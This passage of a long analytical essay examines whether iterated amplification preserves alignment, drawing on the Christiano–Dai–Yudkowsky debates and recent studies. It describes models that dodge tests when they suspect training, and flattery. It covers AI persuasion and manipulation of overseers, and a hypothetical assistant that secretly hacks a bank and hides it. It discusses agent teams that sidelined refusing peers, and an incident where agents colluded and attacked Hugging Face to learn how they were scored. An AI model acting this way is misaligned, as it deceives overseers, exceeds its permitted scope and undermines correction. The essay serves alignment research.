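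A capable system can defeat this test if it suspects that the light checking is staged. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that an intelligent system may deliberately avoid catastrophic behaviour when it suspects that it is in training. Testing can also miss failures because they are rare. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of showing any failure. The Center therefore treats the testers as a process that produces inputs, and aims to estimate the probability that this process would produce a catastrophic one, even when nobody can find an example. Passing the three tests is therefore much weaker evidence about a capable model than failing them.

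### Cases that resist the division

Flattery is the most familiar hard case. If people reward answers they like, training will favour agreement, whether or not anyone intended it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants in its experiments rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again, so their feedback would tend to reward flattery rather than correct it.

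A model may flatter users out of a habit of agreeing, without pursuing anything, even though flattery looks malign on the tests above. Flattery recurs across models, leans in one direction, and is probably worst where the user can't check the answer. To distinguish habit from the pursuit of approval, engineers could tell the assistant that someone other than the lawyer will grade its review, and that this grader dislikes her draft. An assistant that agrees out of habit will keep praising the draft, while one that pursues approval will start criticising it. An honest assistant's opinion of the draft shouldn't depend on who is grading.

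Even a system that does pursue approval may not be very dangerous. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences, most likely certain forms of reward-seeking, are easy to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. It proposes satisfying these preferences as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously, unless this would make the AI less useful or risk giving it more ambitious aims. If this is right, whether a reward-seeker's aims conflict with people's depends partly on how its developers treat it, so the same model could be benign or malign.

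Some writers define "benign" differently. BoMAI is a theoretical agent that answers an operator's questions inside a sealed room. Its designers called it benign because it has no reason to seek anything outside the room. Dai objected that it would still manipulate the operator's mind if that earned the most reward. On Christiano's definition, such manipulation is malign however narrow its purpose, so proving a system "benign" in the BoMAI sense would not establish the invariant that his induction needs.

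Christiano himself raised a different difficulty, which also arises for Dai's overseer who maximises an approximate utility function. If an AI searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its guess at a person's preferences, even a small, honest error in the guess makes it work against that person. If it were choosing among three draft reviews, the same error would probably give the lawyer a slightly worse review. Whether a mistake stays harmless therefore depends partly on how hard the system searches. The search gets more powerful in later rounds, so an error that engineers rightly excused in A[2] may need fixing before anyone trains A[6].

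The same caution applies to flattery. A[2] may flatter without any hostile aim, but the lawyer uses its answers to judge the work that trains A[3]. For the induction, developers should treat persistent flattery as a loss of the property, even if they believe it began as a habit.

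## Checking the starting point: is the human overseer aligned?

All of these tests need someone who can recognise a faulty review. Under premise (1), the process starts with such a person, and both the overseer H and the first assistant A[0] have the property. If the property is being benign, the premise is easy to satisfy for A[0], since random answers are benign. For H, being a loyal lawyer isn't enough, because training uses only her answers, and a loyal person can give answers that don't reflect her loyalty.

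### What the premise has to specify

To check whether H is aligned, developers have to specify with whom, on which questions, with how much time and under what pressure. A lawyer, for example, may serve her company faithfully but care little about its customers. She may be reliable on supply contracts but not on mergers, or when she has a day to work on a contract but not when she has ten minutes. She may resist an ordinary salesman but give way to someone who has studied what convinces her.

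A testable version of the claim that the human overseer, H, is aligned would specify an operator, a range of questions, the time allowed for each question and a limit on what H is shown. It would then say that, within those bounds, H tries to do what the operator wants, and her answers are good enough for a student model to learn to try to do the same. Like intent alignment, this allows for mistakes, but not so many that her answers no longer show what she intends.

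The human overseer also has to stay aligned for a long time. A person who spent ten minutes on each question would need 1,000 to 4,000 hours to answer as many questions as the hand-written overseer did for each toy problem. That is roughly six months to two years of full-time work, and people get tired and bored.

The lawyer (H) also takes part in every round of amplification, whereas a proof by induction about whole numbers checks its first case only once. She must therefore still be aligned when she reads answers from A[5], which may be far better argued than anything she had encountered when the developers approved her.

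### Fragments and disagreements

If the overseer is her own operator, premise (1) seems true by definition, since a person presumably tries to do what she wants. But her wishes concern the whole situation, while the training data may record only her responses to parts of it. Suppose someone asks the lawyer whether clause 14 caps the supplier's liability, and she correctly answers that it does, at $50,000. If she had known the contract was worth $10 million, she would have added a warning. Her intentions are the same in both cases, but a student that learns from the short answer won't learn to add the warning.

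Dai makes a deeper version of this point in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where he compares the overseer to a translator. A translator knows a lot that she can't put into words and can use only when she sees a whole sentence in context. If she gets the sentence in small pieces, she can't use much of that knowledge. Dai thinks being helpful while leaving the user in charge depends on the same kind of knowledge. When he tries it himself, he seems to form a picture of the user, use it to interpret the request, and look for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, the user's control. He can't fully observe how he does this, so he couldn't write instructions for copies of himself that each handle a fragment of the task.

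Christiano proposed breaking tasks into small pieces for security, because a short and common question is less likely to contain something that distorts the overseer's judgment. He accepted that this "replaces our original human overseer with an impoverished overseer", one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Dai expected such an overseer to be too literal, since people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. The system could later learn what helpfulness means from books or by questioning other people, but questioning people would raise the same dilemma, since long exchanges might corrupt them and short ones wouldn't convey enough. Dai saw no clear way for the system to learn corrigibility safely.

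Christiano replied that many of the resulting errors would be failures of competence. In one example from the discussion, a user asks an assistant to make money, and it secretly hacks his bank because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano didn't count this as incorrigible, but said it would be if the assistant hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He also thought that competent agents could probably avoid such a mistake, and that it wasn't severe enough to stop people from correcting the system. His reply works for single errors, but it doesn't show that a student could learn a helpful disposition from fragments in which that disposition barely appears.

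*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on this. In its experiments, a model split difficult questions into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the model's subtasks covered what each conversation was about, which doesn't help anyone see whether an AI in it was deceiving people. The result is what we would expect if Dai's argument is right, but it is only suggestive because it rests on at most about thirty deception questions.

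Judging a question in fragments is riskier when overseers disagree. Suppose a company should sign a contract only if the liability cap is high enough and the delivery terms are acceptable, and three lawyers judge both points. Anna accepts both, Ben accepts only the cap, and Carla accepts only the delivery terms. Each point has majority support, so an assistant that learns the majority view on each will advise the company to sign. Yet two of the three lawyers would reject the contract as a whole. All three are loyal, and the bad advice comes from the rule for combining their answers. Developers who use a panel have to treat that rule as part of H and check it too.

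### Inputs far from ordinary experience

Dai's comparison of a person to an AI tested on only a narrow range of inputs applies to every kind of unusual input, not just fragments. Dai came to believe that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and behave badly all around it. This is a stronger claim than the one most people would accept, that human judgment has some rare bugs.

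A well-meaning assistant could lead H out of that region without trying to. Suppose A[4] drafts a thousand explanations of a clause and sends the lawyer the one it predicts she will find most convincing. This selects for clarity if her judgment is sound, but if her judgment has a flaw, some drafts may happen to exploit it, and those will tend to score highest. Dai made the same point about values, arguing that an AI working out how to make the world better for people may in effect be searching for options that people rate highly only because their judgment has failed.

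Shah thought the analogy with trained models was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures very close to their training data. Dai agreed that gut feeling and explicit reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they want to believe. He saw cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people had already defeated this safeguard in others, and doubted that it would withstand a stronger optimiser.

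Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection. He gave the example of a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, which conflicts with the gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. This matters for Christiano's answer to Dai, which depends on people getting better through reflection.

### Whether Christiano's answer covers manipulation

Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He argued that an imperfect overseer is enough if she has no harmful aims and is good enough at reflection to improve. In his reply to Dai, he proposed that researchers first reliably avoid behaviour that undermines correction. They would then find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which an imperfect system gets better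 over time, and make the system competent enough to start inside it.

Since an aligned H can still train an unaligned AI, Christiano also wanted researchers to work out what other conditions H must meet and make sure she meets them. Part of this is advice on what to ask. In his example, an overseer who asks for the fastest way to make the user some toast might get an answer that includes making sure nobody can interfere, so she should instead ask for the fastest way that leaves the user in control, or ask for the drawbacks along with the method. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) observed that even getting informative or accurate answers from an AI was an unsolved problem. Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method that would ensure it.

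His answer to deliberate manipulation by the assistants works only as long as the induction holds. Premise (2) assumes that A[n] has the property, and a benign assistant isn't trying to deceive the lawyer. But if one round has gone wrong, she faces a capable assistant with harmful aims, and her good aims won't protect her from it. They don't protect her from outsiders either. A supplier can draft a contract to mislead its readers, and a benign assistant may pass on the misleading passage because it was misled too.

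Reflection helps with errors that leave the ability to reflect intact. If the lawyer misreads a liability clause, she may notice when she next sees a similar one. If someone persuades her that liability clauses don't matter, she will stop reading them, and more time to think may only give her more reasons for skipping them. So Christiano's answer covers honest mistakes well but manipulation poorly. He allowed that the overseer could be a person in a protected environment, or an idealised version of a person, rather than someone exposed to the whole world. This is sensible, but it makes the protection part of premise (1), so developers need to know how much protection people require.

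### How well people resist and judge AI systems

People are bad at resisting persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and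 an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey. This offers limited reassurance about an overseer, because the engineers will have collected her answers long before the effect wears off.

Most participants were probably not on their guard, and a lawyer whose job is to check claims might do better. But accuracy mattered little. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Persuaders who made more checkable claims, true or false, tended to be more persuasive, and the AI systems made about 37 per conversation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of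 citations. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Such a limit would help the lawyer, but she would still face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater.

An overseer should be persuaded by good arguments, so what matters is whether she is persuaded more readily when the assistant is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reasoning questions with known answers. Participants answered thirty questions and then discussed five of them with a model. The researchers told the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and for a wrong answer with the others.

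Participants came to trust the models differently when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, as the 123 students in the first experiment did. The reliable model persuaded people 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that was always right. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and in the no-feedback experiments most like the first, the final conversation was about the question the participant felt least sure of. People with firmer views might therefore resist better. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

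Like the people without feedback, the lawyer will almost never learn which of her reviews were right. If she could, engineers could train the model on that information and would have much less need for the scheme.

More effort doesn't reliably fix this. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 non-experts questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language, along with a model to consult. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting its answers. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about twenty minutes per question checking a model's answers online, which made them more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

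In the first study, participants who read arguments the model had written for both possible answers before questioning it did better than the others on questions that the model got wrong, though not significantly better overall. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They also observed that many people who caught the model's errors did so by drawing out contradictions, which a competent deceiver would avoid.

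Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness with a newer model and more than 420 participants. On questions where the model had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations, and human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The suggestions mostly passed on the model's correct answers and did little to help people catch its mistakes.

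People sometimes fail to benefit from what a model knows. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, with nobody trying to deceive them. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their normal sources. A lawyer and an AI assistant may therefore do badly together even if each does well alone, so developers have to test the pair.

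These studies mostly tested laypeople, who knew less about contracts than a lawyer does. But the scheme is meant for questions that no one can check unaided, so by the later rounds the lawyer will be in much the same position as the laypeople were.

### When the first judge is a model

Developers now often have a model grade training answers first, using principles written by people. Anthropic's constitutional AI is the best-known example. Premise (1) then becomes the claim that the principles express what the operator wants and that the model applies them as their authors intended.

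The principles have the same limitation as Dai's translator, because they contain only what the people who wrote them could put into words. "Prefer the review that best protects the company" doesn't specify how hard to press a supplier that the company will need next year. The judge is also a trained model, so the starting point already has the risks of any model that learns from people. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor and may be open to deceptive inputs. However, a model judge doesn't get tired, and developers can give it the same case in a thousand different wordings, which would be impractical with a lawyer.

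People still have to approve the AI judge. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) had 300 people read a judge's reasoning and say whether they agreed with its verdicts. A majority consistently did, but the paper warns that seeing the reasoning had probably swayed them. People easily accept a model's arguments when they have no feedback, so such agreement is weak evidence that a judge is sound. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of model judges, used human graders for comparison. They graded the answers themselves, with the same information the models would have, before seeing the policy that defined the right grades. To check whether a judge applies their principles correctly, developers should compare its verdicts with independent grades like these.

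### A checklist for accepting a base case

Before training starts, developers should settle five things about the person, panel or model that will serve as H.

1. The range of questions. They should list the kinds of question that H will answer and send everything else to someone who can handle it. They should also give H some whole contracts and, weeks later, fragments of the same contracts, to see whether the answers still fit together.

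2. The screening of inputs. They should limit how long and how fast the assistants' messages can be, and show H the best case for the opposite answer before she decides. They also need to confirm that the screening hasn't removed the context she needs.

3. The time allowed. H should answer a sample of questions again with much more time. If many of her answers change, the normal limit is too short. Comparing her first hour of work with her last will show whether she is doing too much in a day.

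4. The error rate on ordinary questions, using questions whose answers the testers know. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a lawyer who always agrees with it scores 95% and catches nothing. Testers should therefore report separately how often she is right when the assistant is wrong.

5. The error rate on deliberately misleading questions. A persuasive model should argue for wrong answers, with honest advice mixed in so that H can't pass by rejecting everything, and without any feedback during the test. Someone has to check the traps as well, since reviewers of *PersEvalBench* flagged 12 deliberately faulty answers for revision. If H resists all of 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that she gives in to fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. They should repeat the test before each round, using a persuader at least as capable as the assistant she is about to consult.

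## Checking amplification: does a system of aligned parts stay aligned?

Even if the lawyer passes all five checks and her assistants are trustworthy too, the argument needs premise (2), that if H and A[n] have the property, so does Amplify(H, A[n]), the team they form together. This seems obvious for ten honest copies and one contract, because the lawyer reads every answer and knows why she recommends what she does. It is less obvious in later rounds, because A[n] stands in for all the consultations of earlier rounds. By the fifth round, the team's work corresponds to that of an enormous organisation, and perhaps no member could say why the organisation reached its conclusion.

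### Good people inside a computation nobody understands

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky begins with a point he expects Christiano to accept, which is that a system made entirely of aligned parts can still produce unaligned output. Premise (2) therefore needs some further assumption, and Yudkowsky wants to know what it is.

Yudkowsky explains the problem by reversing the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment. Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks only English but follows written rules for handling slips of paper, so that sensible Chinese comes out. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese, because nothing in it does. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the person can't. But then the person has no influence over what the system says. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside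 can't make it order something they like.

Yudkowsky argues that good will fails to carry over from the parts to the whole in the same way. Suppose a crowd of kind and honest people each operate one element of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Their kindness doesn't pass to the program the machine runs. Even if they are allowed to write a different symbol whenever they see fit, they can't use that freedom to prevent harm, because they don't know which symbols would cause it. Yudkowsky usually imagines an agent's alignment as applying to the things the agent understands.

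Yudkowsky had a reason to expect amplification to look like this. When he asked Christiano what a large team would look like before training compressed it into one model, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers. None of them sees the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps appropriate. The one-day limit exists because engineers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

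Yudkowsky made the objection concrete with a task. The workers start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop for good. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. Acceleration gives people a feel for a second derivative, but he picked this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without real calculus use it in a design. The only way he could see for the workers to succeed was to run, step by step, an AI program that none of them understood, and then they couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or evil.

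The objection has less force when one person can follow the whole job, as the lawyer can with a single contract. But Christiano himself had described a much harder case, in which people who have never seen calculus, each working for one day, must together write a good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nobody can learn the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that state the theory correctly. He said this sounded like a hard problem.

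### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that he had never relied on the claim that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks specific optimisation pressures produce misalignment, rather than complexity alone. He therefore wants to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat.

People can safely contribute to a result they don't understand, as long as the procedure that combines their work doesn't select for something harmful. If a thousand clerks each add up one column of a ledger, the total is right even though none of them understands the company's finances, because adding the columns doesn't bias the total in anyone's favour. Similarly, not every part of a computation has to be guided by good intentions if no part works against them.

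The reply depends on that condition, and Yudkowsky described a case in which it fails. A large enough team might in effect run a genetic algorithm, using its members' approval as the score. Such an algorithm generates many candidates, keeps the ones that score best and produces variations on them. He expected a process much cleverer than the members to find ways of manipulating them into approving. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". He wrote that amplification works only if people can improve capability without such optimisation.

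He also listed the pressures that worried him. To stay competitive, people in the team may deliberately run powerful optimisation that they can't align. Ideas may spread through the team because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true or useful. A person who is safe in most situations may occasionally start to pursue a harmful goal. In the contract example, a lawyer might run an automated search for the most persuasive wording, copies might keep passing on a misleading rule of thumb because it saves time, and a copy might react to an odd clause by working against the company.

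One commenter objected that there is obviously pressure toward misalignment even among normal people, since people hired to act for others often serve themselves instead. Christiano replied that human employees have an evolutionary history of self-interest. He also said that removing the pressure was his goal, and that he hadn't claimed to have reached it. He thought there were plausible ways to deal with each of the three pressures, but their plausibility isn't enough to establish premise (2).

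### The premise this adds

Christiano's reply changes what premise (2) has to assert. A more careful version would be:

2*. If H and A[n] have the property, and their team selects only for things the operator wants and judges them well enough that selecting harder doesn't favour something else, then Amplify(H, A[n]) has the property.

Selection here includes any step where the team generates several possibilities and keeps some of them, whether drafts, plans, theories or methods of working. Premise (2*) is much easier to believe than premise (2), but it is useful only if teams that obey the restriction can still do the work. A team that never searches for anything may be safe but no cleverer than one of its members. Christiano traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this question of whether people can break difficult thinking into parts.

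Christiano defines two terms to make the question about ability precise. If a policy is a rule for turning inputs into actions, policy B is reachable from policy A when repeatedly amplifying A can produce B. An obstruction is a division of all policies into a lower and an upper group such that no amplification of a policy in the lower group is as good as any policy in the upper group. Proving that an obstruction exists would show where the scheme stops. For example, if answering a question requires a fact that only one person knows, and people can learn it only by questioning her for longer than the time limit, adding more helpers won't supply it.

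Yudkowsky's example of a process that stalls is a neural network that plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer. Engineers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first would reach after 100 steps, run the second network further, and repeat. If the original network doesn't keep improving indefinitely, neither will its successors, because the loop has no outside measure of whether they are playing better. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

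In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one participant found it plausible that large teams of scientists, working for a week each, could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. The participant was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, although they would do about ten thousand times as much thinking as 100,000 scientists with a week each. A week leaves time to absorb what others have found and add to it. The participant feared that people with only ten minutes would become "human transistors", like the people in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy.

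Christiano thought that groups could divide up knowledge as well as labour. For example, each person could keep track of a different constraint that a theory must satisfy. He saw more difficulty with strokes of insight, which a team might have to replace with a brute-force search through huge numbers of ideas. Such a search is a powerful optimiser, and it may turn up an idea that defeats the process for judging ideas. So the team needs a secure evaluator, which can be much larger than the search. He hoped that judging an idea would always require easier searches than finding it, so that the same method could secure those searches in turn.

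Another commenter objected that this only moves the alignment problem into the strategy for combining the parts, where it is as hard as before, and that the members' alignment hardly matters if they simply carry out their steps. This is largely right about teams whose members don't understand any of the work. But members who understand part of it can refuse a step or report a suspicious result, and whether they do depends partly on their alignment. Premise (2*) requires both aligned members and a safe procedure, and most of the unsolved difficulty lies in the procedure.

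Experiments could show whether restricted teams are capable enough. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break down tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as transistors, and if so, he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, he told a reader that these hadn't appeared, and that progress on easier problems was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

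### A knockout run by honest assistants

A small calculation shows how an insecure evaluator affects an honest team. The lawyer wants a short message telling her what to do about a contract. Copies of A[4] write 1,048,576 drafts and enter them in a 20-round knockout. For each pair of drafts, a copy truthfully and correctly reports which one the lawyer would rate higher, and that draft advances.

Suppose a draft's rating is the sum of its real merit and its persuasive trickery, such as an air of certainty or a frightening example that doesn't apply. Across the drafts, the two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Some drafts turned out tricky even though nobody intended it.

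The draft with the highest rating wins every match, so it always wins the knockout. The highest of about a million draws from a bell curve is on average 4.87 standard deviations above the mean. The sum of merit and trickery has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's rating is on average about 4.87 × 1.41 = 6.9 points above the mean. Merit and trickery vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that difference. This puts the winner about 3.4 standard deviations above average on both, and fewer than one draft in 3,000 is that tricky.

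All 1,048,575 comparisons were honest, but the team has still searched as hard for a manipulative message as for a good one. The lawyer is unlikely to notice the manipulation, because the message is also much better than usual. If the message then becomes a training example for the next assistant, A[5], that assistant learns to produce the manipulation directly.

The team could make the message less manipulative by stopping earlier, but its merit would fall in the same proportion. The winner scores about 2.3 on both merit and trickery with ten rounds and 1,024 drafts, and about 1.0 on both with three rounds and eight drafts.

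Using more judges works better if they have different weaknesses. Suppose ten lawyers value merit in the same way but fall for unrelated tricks, and the copies predict the average of their ratings. A trick that works on one lawyer then adds only a tenth as much to the score. The winner's merit rises to about 4.6, and its trickery against any one lawyer drops to about 0.5. This requires predicting ten times as many ratings and finding ten people whose weaknesses are unrelated. Ten copies of one lawyer would share her weaknesses, so the result would not change.

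Instead of predicting ratings, the team's copies could score each draft against a checklist of points that the lawyer can state in advance, such as whether the draft names the liability cap and whether its advice follows from the clauses it cites. Let q be the share of the variation in merit that the checklist captures, and suppose that trickery has no effect on the score. The winner's merit is then 4.87 × √q, and its trickery is average. Merit is 3.4 if the checklist captures half the variation, the same as in the original knockout, and 1.5 if it captures a tenth.

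| Procedure | Winner's merit | Winner's trickery | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating, 20 rounds | 3.4 | 3.4 | None beyond the search |
| Predicted rating, 10 rounds | 2.3 | 2.3 | A third of the merit |
| Average of ten judges, 20 rounds | 4.6 | 0.5 per judge | Ten judges with unrelated weaknesses |
| Checklist covering half of merit, 20 rounds | 3.4 | 0 | The lawyer can say what makes half the difference |
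| Checklist covering a tenth of merit, 20 rounds | 1.5 | 0 | More than half the merit |

In this example, safety requires no sacrifice when people can explain at least half of what makes a draft good, but it requires a substantial one when they can't. This is a problem for tasks that depend on the unspoken knowledge Dai described. The checklist figures are also optimistic, because a search through a million drafts could find one that satisfies every item and is still misleading.

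Engineers can look for the same pattern in a real team. Wherever the team generates candidates and keeps one, they can vary the number of candidates and ask independent experts to score the winners without telling them how many candidates each one beat. In the toy case, ratings would rise by two points for every point of merit. A similar gap between the ratings and the experts' scores would show that the step violates the condition in (2*), at least if the experts don't fall for the same tricks as the lawyer.

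### What happens when developers combine AI agents

Developers now routinely build teams of AI agents, so researchers can compare a team with a single agent that runs on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on twelve tasks where a business goal conflicts with ethics. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client, in scenarios based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. A model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

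The teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. On a task about selling painkillers, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found a gap. The researchers claim only that such cases exist in realistic settings, and say that other models may not behave this way.

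Some agents in the consultancies refused to take part. The others stopped emailing them and passed their work to colleagues who were still contributing, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to refuse. This is the kind of selection pressure Christiano warned about. It could arise without any agent trying to suppress objections, as long as each one preferred to write to colleagues who answered with useful work.

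In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and for ways to close it. In one of their tasks, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which alone would bring the average cost to $1,080 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

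Each team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight modules, and eight programmers, who each wrote one. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for a single agent on the same model, which means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task. A team's good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on the next.

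The main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team often didn't test the assembled program, and when they did see it failing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that oversteps can also do damage. Unlike Yudkowsky's workers, who can't protect the whole because they don't understand it, these programmers could have understood the whole program, but nobody had made them responsible for it.

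Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A shared chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The only remedy that worked reliably across models was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer both responsible for meeting them and able to change any module.

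That is encouraging for the first round of amplification, where the lawyer already has this role. Further down an imagined tree of helpers, a copy that gets a fragment of a question is like a programmer with one module. The result suggests including the overall purpose with every subquestion and letting any copy raise a concern about the whole. But the extra context makes the questions longer and less common, which weakens the protection Christiano hoped to get from short, common ones.

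*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) also reports that safety failed to carry over in six leading models when a principal model split up a task and delegated the parts, a setup close to amplification, with no attacker involved. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the arrangement of agents matters and that their alignment and scale don't settle the outcome. It reports that changing the order in which agents act can change the result dramatically, even when they all have the same ethical instructions. The model matters too, since the sepsis teams all had the same arrangement but their gaps ranged from 1 point to 59.

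None of this strictly refutes premise (2), which is about parts that are aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that the group studies it reviews use different notions of alignment, and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In the sepsis task, the operator had asked for low costs as well as few missed cases, so a cheap program isn't clear proof of bad intent. But no real assistant will be perfectly aligned either. Developers can't assume that a team of assistants will behave about as well as each one does alone, and have to test the team separately.

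### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone intending it, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

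Wijk and colleagues think the agents could do things as a group that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have done alone. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others. Useful habits also spread by imitation, as when one agent invented a personal inbox to keep its messages separate and others copied it. The inbox was only a convenience, but it shows how easily behaviour can spread through a group that nobody is directing.

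The group was much worse at restraining itself. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The agents did sometimes heed an objection. When one asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. The investigators warn that the AI agents they relied on heavily to read the transcripts often made mistakes, so the smaller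 counts are uncertain.

The incident is strong evidence against relying on copies of a model to keep one another in check. It isn't a counterexample to premise (2), because nobody had shown that the agents were individually aligned. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for ways to cheat before they discovered the message board. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The agents also had no overseer to ask the questions and combine the answers, as amplification does.

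To turn the incident into a test of premise (2), researchers would first have to isolate each agent from the others and give it impossible tasks. They could then group only the agents that reported the problem instead of trying to cheat, put the group under an overseer, and see whether it reports the problem too.

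## Checking distillation: what an imperfect copy is guaranteed to keep

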